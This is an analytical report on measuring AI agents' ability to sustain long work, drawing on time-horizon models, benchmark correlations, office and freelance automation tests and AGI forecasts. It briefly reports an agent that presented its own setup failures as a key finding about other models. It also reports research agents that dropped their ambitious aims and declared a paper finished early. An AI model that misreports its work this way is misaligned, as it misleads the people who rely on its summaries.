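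Real jobs can be easier or harder than these assumptions imply. Many can continue after a mistake, as when a vending business loses a few dollars on a bad order. But errors aren't always independent, because a mistake that stays in an agent's notes can cause others.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time and supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute. Its chance of completing a task is then

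$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If this were right, success on short tasks would predict success on long ones almost perfectly. For example, an agent that completes 98% of tasks that take a person ten minutes would complete half of those that take a person just under six hours.

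Ord found that his formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Under the formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The formula fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

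Claude Opus 4.5 is a harder test of Ord's formula. METR initially estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. From the 50% horizon, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

Even so, Opus 4.5 could have had a constant failure rate on every single task. Suppose that 60% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and the other 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

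| Human working time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 94% | 12% | 61% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

This invented mix reproduces both of METR's figures. The agent already fails many of the hard tasks at 27 minutes, which makes the 80% horizon short. By 93 minutes it fails nearly all of them, so making tasks longer mostly reduces success on the easy ones, and that falls slowly. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

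A mix of tasks is probably not the whole explanation. METR (2026) reports that the curve-fitting mistake it corrected in March had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. But even if the correction cut Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by the full 20%, Ord's formula would still predict an 80% horizon of 74 minutes. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length seem to matter more. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that allowing for these differences changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

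An agent's average on short tasks can be a poor predictor of its average on long ones, even if it works the same way on both. Opus 4.5 had an 80% success rate at 27 minutes. Ord's formula would have used that to put its 50% horizon at 84 minutes, less than a third of what METR measured.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

If errors pile up, an agent should become more likely to fail the longer it works. If it learns from the task and corrects itself, it should become less likely to fail. Hamilton (2026) looked for such a change by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study when machines break down, to METR's data:

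$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale, and $k$ determines how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is lower and rises if $k$ is higher. Hamilton estimated $k$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later, while an AI agent has a higher failure rate throughout.

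These results persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard rate. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because with $k$ at 0.6, roughly his figure for AI agents in general, its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes. Ord also noted that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. No one can tell from the data which curve to trust, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs a reliable agent.

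The falling failure rate may also be an illusion. In the invented mix above, the rate is constant within every task but appears to fall in the overall curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that with a curve of METR's type, any agent whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could have a constant failure rate on each task, with rates that differ between tasks. Opus 4.5's ratio was 0.09. The rate within each task could even be rising.

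Zhao's solution is to look at repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent has a constant failure rate $r$ on a task of length $t$, it succeeds once with probability $e^{-rt}$ and twice in a row with probability $e^{-2rt}$, which is also its chance of completing one task twice as long. The agent's two-out-of-two success rate should therefore match its success rate on tasks of double the length. This holds even if tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the agent should complete a double-length task more often than it succeeds twice in a row at the original length.

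METR's data show no sign of this. For all five leading models in the original data, two attempts both succeeded more often than a constant or falling rate would allow. In the newer data, this was true of three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, the result was not clear for any of the ten leading models. (Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, so independent checks would be valuable.)

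A rising failure rate is one explanation. Another is that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than human working time, so a two-hour task is more than twice as hard as a one-hour task from the start. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Carrying out somebody else's plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task simple enough that they could vary its length at will. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Each word determined the next step, so the model needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the experiment measured only whether it could keep carrying out a trivial procedure.

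Without reasoning before they answered, most of the models got the first step right almost every time but soon made errors. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though most of the small ones could also do a single step.

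The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the history was not their main problem. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. This may be because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, including patterns of mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove this effect.

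Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer did not lose accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They no longer had their reasoning from previous turns and didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so reasoning may have helped by letting them approach each turn afresh. Deleting old history also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their work did not completely stop earlier errors from reducing their accuracy.

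Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, models that answered immediately managed only a handful. With reasoning, the longest lists that models could add up with at least 80% accuracy were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

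If every step had to be right, GPT-5's result would imply 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points would be too small for any ordinary reasoning test to detect, yet it would account for a fivefold difference in length.

These results support the first side because reasoning let models do longer tasks, and the second because models that were nearly perfect at one step broke down within 15. A test of single steps would not have shown this difference. The models are now over a year old, and a short program could add the numbers without errors, so the step counts matter less than the effect of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests, including one of online shopping.

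Agents can also benefit from remembering their past. Astra did much better at ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. Whether memory helps probably depends on what the next step needs. To continue a running total, an agent needs only the last correct figure, but a player who forgets why a door opened has to find out again. Over long stretches of work, an agent needs to keep what it has learned without repeating its mistakes. Reasoning models can fail to do this, as o3-mini did when it got stuck typing out tool names in Vending-Bench.

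### Do good scores go together?

Another way to test the link is to check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate of how much variation two rankings share, about 62% for benchmarks of the same kind and 46% for different kinds.

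But much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size predicts reading ability well because both increase with age, but it doesn't help predict which ten-year-old reads best. Similarly, models released years apart differ on almost any task, and Epoch AI says this helps explain some high correlations, including those involving METR's time horizons and FrontierMath. A strong correlation over several years therefore doesn't show that mathematics scores can predict which of two current agents is better.

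Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that together reproduce most of the differences between models. Epoch found one large component, which it treats as general capability, and a much smaller one that was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored highly on the smaller component if they were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics relative to their general capability. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

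The smaller component matters more here than its size suggests, because it separates mathematical reasoning from acting as an agent. Other evidence also suggests that this difference is real. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for mathematics and software. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep the estimated difficulty of each benchmark but recalculate the models' abilities from one field's results. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. A Claude model could therefore score higher than a rival with the same general index in software but lower in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general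 index in that field.

Researchers haven't agreed on how many underlying abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one that same year. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few kinds of ability. This is a particular problem for sustained agency, because a factor analysis can't reveal a separate ability to keep going for months if no test in the set lasts that long.

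### From test scores to time horizons

The strongest statistical evidence that general test scores predict success at longer work is the link between the ECI and METR's horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* explains that, among the models METR had tested, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so by this rule GPT-5's horizon should be four doublings longer, or 16 times as long. The rule is popular because it gives estimates for models that METR hasn't tested. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, for example, applies the same approach to Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

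In Epoch's own regression, the index accounted for 92% of the variation in the horizons (R² = 0.92), according to Aigazine. However, the index also includes software benchmarks, so it isn't a pure measure of reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, tried predicting horizons from one benchmark at a time, and the median R² fell to 0.62, according to a summary of the paper. Some benchmarks did better, but each of those had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so their success could be due to chance.

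Even the combined index can put models in the wrong order. Aigazine reported that Epoch's regression predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5. METR's early estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, nearly twice the prediction. An underestimate was expected, because most of METR's tasks involve software, and Claude models do better at software than their general index suggests. The evidence is weak, though, because the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate extended down to 1 hour and 49 minutes, well below Epoch's prediction.

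The kind of work can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) reports that models had fairly similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when using a computer by sight. By the five-point rule, that difference equals 27 to 33 ECI points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The same model could therefore be years further along in one kind of long task than in another. These results come from older models, and computer use has improved since, but they show why we can't safely apply the rule outside the tasks that produced it.

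### The same models at calculation and in business

All of METR's tasks end, so its horizons can't show whether reasoning predicts success at running something indefinitely. The most direct evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested some of the same models on calculations and in their simulated vending business. In the calculation test, the model first attempts a problem and then learns the correct answer. In one version it also gets an explanation and working code. It then has to solve a related problem with new inputs. Five models took both this test and the harder business test, with phishing and machine faults:

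| | Solved after seeing only the answer | Solved after seeing the method | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 78% | $338 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 64% | $2,433 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 10% | 64% | near −$500 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 0% | 90% | near −$500 |
| Hy3 Preview | 0% | 44% | $1,555 |

(Gemini took the calculation test in its preview version.)

GPT-5.4 was the best at working out a method from the answer alone, but it earned about a seventh as much as Gemini, which scored almost the same. DeepSeek was the best at applying a method it was given, but it lost nearly all its money. Nobody supplies the method in the vending business. If we treat Doubao and DeepSeek as tied on profit, the rank correlation with profit is about 0.3 for the answer-only score and about −0.6 for the score with the method given.

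With five models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, and a strong link could easily go undetected. The business test also sends the model a new request for each decision, containing the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent events. A model that reasons well from a full history might do badly under those conditions. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the best problem solver in a group of current models will also be the best manager.

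Solving problems well didn't predict learning from experience either. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model asks up to 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation behind a strange story. It attempts each story once with no preparation and once after seeing the solutions to six others. Gemini had the highest final score, 44 out of 100, but seeing the solutions had raised its score by only about 3 points, which could be chance. Qwen 3.6 Plus finished with 37 after improving by nearly 13 points, the only clear gain among the five models. Gemini would be the better choice for an employer who needs an answer today, but the rate of improvement might matter more for a job that lasts months. Six stories are too few to show whether Qwen would keep improving.

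## How well do test scores carry over to real work?

Employers can give an agent some of their own work, instead of choosing a benchmark, and decide whether they would accept the result from an employee. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and the agents failed every task. His colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the autumn of 2026.

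### Eleven tasks from one office

Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham chose 11 tasks for the Epoch Automation Reports from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each had their own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. Each model got one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch then graded the work by hand against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee.

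*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met 100%. In November, Hong tested six models, including the successors to both leaders, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the 100% standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

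In the October tests, the leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

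Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made this mistake would need to redo the analysis, and a manager who trusted the summary would be misinformed.

The rubric reflects one small organisation's standards, and another office might not mind a cluttered chart. The average also misses some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the other 11 tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with full marks would raise the average to about 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay flat for years while AI takes over more of the office's work. The number of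 tasks removed would then be more informative than the score.

### Partial credit and full acceptance

Suppose an office has 20 tasks, each with 20 requirements. One agent meets every requirement on 13 tasks and none on the other seven. Another meets 13 requirements on every task. Both score 65%, but the office can give 13 tasks to the first agent and none to the second. The leading agents in Epoch's evaluation are more like the second, since Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

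Partial credit and full acceptance also improve at different times. If an agent meets each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all 20 with probability $p^{20}$. At 65% per requirement this almost never happens. At 90% the office can accept 12% of the agent's work, at 95% it can accept 36%, and at 99% it can accept 82%. Partial scores could therefore rise for a long time without changing who does the job, and then a small further gain could change it a great deal. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. (Real faults tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads the brief will fail several requirements at once. This makes full acceptance more common than the formula predicts for a given average.)

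AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, simulates office projects that last several weeks, with the necessary information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

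Companies can choose which kind of score to advertise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the day Epoch published its second report, it announced that the model had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. That lead is on the test's partial-credit measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A lead in partial credit is compatible with Epoch's finding that neither model's work was good enough to accept. OpenAI also reported that Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, which is a stricter measure.

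Rejected work can still be useful. If a report takes an employee ten hours, and checking and repairing an agent's draft takes six, the draft saves four hours. But the saving depends on how easily someone can find the faults. An editor can see a cluttered chart at a glance, but discovering that an experiment's main finding comes from a bad setting may take longer than rerunning the experiment. Full acceptance is the better measure of whether an agent can replace a worker, but neither measure shows how much time the agent saves a worker.

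### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies the standard of full acceptance to a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They cover fields including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, any input files, and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's at least as good.

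When the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs released the index, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but no whole number of projects out of 240 gives that rate. The figure probably came from an unfinished count, such as 35 out of 218.

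The sixfold rise reflects both better models and a harness that the Center for AI Safety improved. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a Linux desktop and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the work and sending it back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had this kind of help, so comparing their scores gives better evidence of how the models differ. But Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token.

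100% isn't the right standard for a human-level agent either. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 projects, the evaluators would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work, so the second would score below 100%. Publishing a second freelancer's score would make the 15.8% easier to interpret. The 15.8% would probably still look low, since the Center for AI Safety says that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displays would pass as finished work. In one of them, a ring design, the model rounded off the prongs in a way that looked careless up close.

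Newer models have scored just as low on GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its 206 tasks come from fields where the firm expects the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. When the test came out on November 1, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of that month, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. Safety filters lower both scores by blocking some work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so they may understate the models' skill.

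### When software grades the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use software to grade the answers. Automated grading can overstate an agent's ability, as METR found when it judged work as a whole (holistic scoring). A plausible reason is that a program can pass every test and still be useless to the team that has to maintain it, for example because nobody can follow the code.

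The Center for AI Safety measured the same problem on freelance projects. It built an automated judge, itself an advanced AI agent, that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about as many projects from four older models as humans had, 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two newer models:

| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
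|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Both graders looked at the same work, so the tasks and the agents can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how the judge could go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. Current agents are worst at operating such programs, so the judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades.

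The automated judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But its scores overstated the size of the gains. The newer models did about two to two and a half times as well as the older ones according to the human evaluators, and roughly six times as well according to the judge. A forecaster who relied on the judge would identify the leading model correctly but badly overestimate how fast the field was moving.

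### Success rates inside AI companies

Freelance briefs and office tasks still come from people who set out to test agents. OpenAI and Google have also published data on the work their own staff give to agents. In September, OpenAI published a chart of how often its agents had succeeded at tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. Google released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI updated its own in November.

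Naam concludes from these charts that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the second figure above the one OpenAI reports to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. This adjustment is generous to the agents, because part of an employee's job is to notice that a request is ambiguous and ask what it means.

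Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons expected from METR's tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being much tidier than the real work of improving AI. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

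Part of the gap comes from counting hours of work by people with different levels of experience. METR's human testers are new to the software, and Naam himself cites an estimate that a specialist who knows it could be up to ten times as fast. A six-hour task on METR's scale might then take a Google engineer 36 minutes. A tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- or fourfold gap to explain, while a threefold difference would leave an 11- to 14-fold gap. Some of the gap may also be prediction error, because the expected horizons are extrapolations.

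Growth may also look slow because people hand over harder or vaguer work as agents improve. Suppose that in January 80% of the 20-minute tasks a company gives its agents are routine and 20% are vague. The agents succeed at 85% of the routine tasks and 40% of the vague ones, or 76% overall. By October they succeed at 95% of routine tasks and 55% of vague ones, but the staff now trust them enough that half of the tasks are vague. The overall success rate falls slightly, to 75%, even though the agents have become much better at both kinds of work.

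Naam's adjustment covers tasks that are ambiguous or unsolvable, but not tasks that are harder. Which tasks employees choose can also make agents look better, because employees learn what an agent always gets wrong and stop asking for it. A company could remove most of this uncertainty by saving a sample of January's requests and giving them to each new model. Without such a test, Naam's figures are a better guide to what employees get from agents today than to how fast the agents are improving.

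### What causes the gap?

A model that does well on tests may fail at real work because it lacks context, has an unclear goal, produces work with faults that the tests didn't check for, has poor judgment, or gives up. These causes often occur together, and most of the evidence isn't enough to tell them apart.

The clearest evidence is about aspects of quality that tests don't check. When people and software grade the same freelance projects and their results differ by a factor of two or three, the difference must come from the grading. Differences in grading explain why a test score can be too high, but not why the work was poor.

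The effect of missing context is harder to isolate. Epoch gave its models roughly what a new employee gets, but a new employee can also ask colleagues questions. In AA-Briefcase, the information is available but hard to put together. The Decoder reports that weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that require combining several sources. So more documents would not necessarily help the stronger models. Repeating Epoch's tasks with a colleague available to answer questions would show how much of the 35% shortfall is due to missing context.

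Unclear goals and poor judgment are especially difficult to tell apart, because a vague task requires more judgment. InnovationEval, another Epoch test, avoids the problem by setting a precise goal. Agents have to invent a technique for training AI models that improves performance as much as one from a recent paper that they have never seen. As Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report, the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents knew what counted as success and could measure it, so a vague goal can't account for the result. (The test has so far used only one human technique for comparison, and most human researchers would probably not have invented it either.)

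Some of the freelance failures happen because the agent can't use the software the job requires. An agent that can't operate a 3D design program will deliver a bad 3D model, however good its judgment is.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a project took a professional, which suggests that a lack of persistence isn't their main problem. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a short piece of music. The time a task takes a person therefore predicts an agent's success at programming much better than its success at freelance work in general. The best model had only 38 successes, so a small decline in success on longer projects could go unnoticed. These projects are also much shorter than running a business for months.

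Agents can also work through long tasks when the rules are clear. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its runs at the lowest difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a long strategy game in which decisions depend on earlier ones. At the highest difficulty it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players, so some of its decisions were much worse than theirs.

An experiment with two unpublished papers on AI provides the most detailed evidence on judgment and persistence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave an agent six days to answer each paper's main question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The reviewers knew that AI had written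 the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they made specific complaints about strange choices of method, unsupported conclusions and prose so full of qualifications that it hid the findings.

The two agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering without help, including reading earlier research, setting up the computers and running hundreds of experiments. They also proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget for model use, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.

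An agent may stop early because it lacks persistence or because it wrongly thinks its work is good enough. These agents had reasons to doubt their work. On one of the papers, the agent reviewed its own drafts ten times and never recommended acceptance. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. A tester could reject the paper and tell the agent to use the remaining hours. If the agent then ran better experiments, its main mistake was stopping too soon, but if it added more caveats, it needed better judgment about what to do next, and extra time would have helped little.

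## How does the choice of measure change forecasts?

The agents whose papers the reviewers rejected were better at running experiments than at choosing them. Two forecasters could agree about everything such agents can do and still predict different years for AI that "does research", because one may mean an agent that can run experiments and the other an agent that can tell which experiments are worth running.

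### Different finishing lines

The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns only make sense with some common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers;
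- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of practice.

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for this milestone and October 2032 for a harder question, whose criteria include a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and a robot that can assemble a model car.

None of these criteria requires months of work. The rules on training may delay the first milestone more than any missing ability does, because training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten SAT papers.

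The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. The requirement to cover every occupation explains much of the delay, because falling short in just one is enough to postpone the date, and many occupations involve projects that last for months.

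The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. A forecaster who held both views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. The first is an "automated coder", which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. It needs to keep large software projects going, but people can still choose the projects. Later milestones are an AI that makes the company's human researchers obsolete and an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. According to Naam, the project originally forecast in 2025 that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The project has since updated its forecasts.

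| Milestone | Forecast date | Longest work required |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of over a year (original *AI 2027* scenario) | end of 2027 | over a year of human working time |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 | up to 100 hours of practice at a game |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | probably some hours |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | 2050 | the longest projects in any mainly non-physical job |

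The forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is improving, so the criteria can't explain the whole range. But the gap between 2028 and 2050 says little about that disagreement until both groups have dated the same milestone. (The self-sufficient AI population discussed earlier would be another milestone again, since it needs mines and chip factories.)

### From a working week to a working year

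Even a single milestone can get very different dates from different measures. Take a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the time until it reaches the target is

$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2 \frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

METR's November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, an illustrative starting point of 40 hours would reach 2,000 hours, a fiftyfold increase, after 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months, until mid-2028. The 16 minutes that Naam calculated for work inside OpenAI would have to grow 7,500-fold to reach the same level. That would take 12.9 doublings, or about 46 months, which moves the date to autumn 2030.

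The exact starting horizon makes little difference to the forecast. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index of test scores to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 30 hours instead of 40 adds only a month and a half to the forecast.

What the horizon measures has a much larger effect. METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, while the 16 minutes is for 80%. Naam estimates that benchmarks would predict a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI at 80% success, which would reach 2,000 hours in 28 months. So about eight months of the 26-month difference come from the stricter success rate, and the other 18 from moving from benchmark tasks to a company's own work. Some of those 18 months may reflect whose speed determined the task times, since a company's specialists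 are faster than METR's newcomers.

The calculation also assumes that real work follows the benchmark's doubling time. Naam's data suggest that OpenAI's internal horizon has recently grown more slowly, although harder requests from staff could have produced the same pattern. A longer doubling time does the most damage to the forecast that has furthest to go:

| Doubling time | From 40 hours | From 16 minutes |
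|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | 46 months |
| 7 months, METR's original trend | 40 months | 90 months |
| 12 months, for illustration | 68 months | 154 months |

An agent that reached 2,000 hours on METR's scale would not necessarily be able to run a business for a year, because METR's tasks all have an end point. Running a business also involves waiting for customers to respond, however fast the manager thinks.

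### What a trend can predict

Trends in test scores are best at predicting more scores of the same kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data that Epoch had held back, which is a better check than how well they fit the data used to draw them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

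A curve fitted to scores on a single test can soon give wrong forecasts. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, and a straight line through the first few results would not have predicted that rise. A composite index avoids some of this problem, but it can't show improvement in an ability that none of its tests measures.

Converting an index into a time horizon adds another source of error. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* equated Claude Mythos Preview's jump on the index with about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. It therefore predicted a horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tasks were too short to check the prediction. The gain seems to have been smaller at 80% success, where Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours, up from a little over one for Opus 4.6, which is fewer than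 two doublings.

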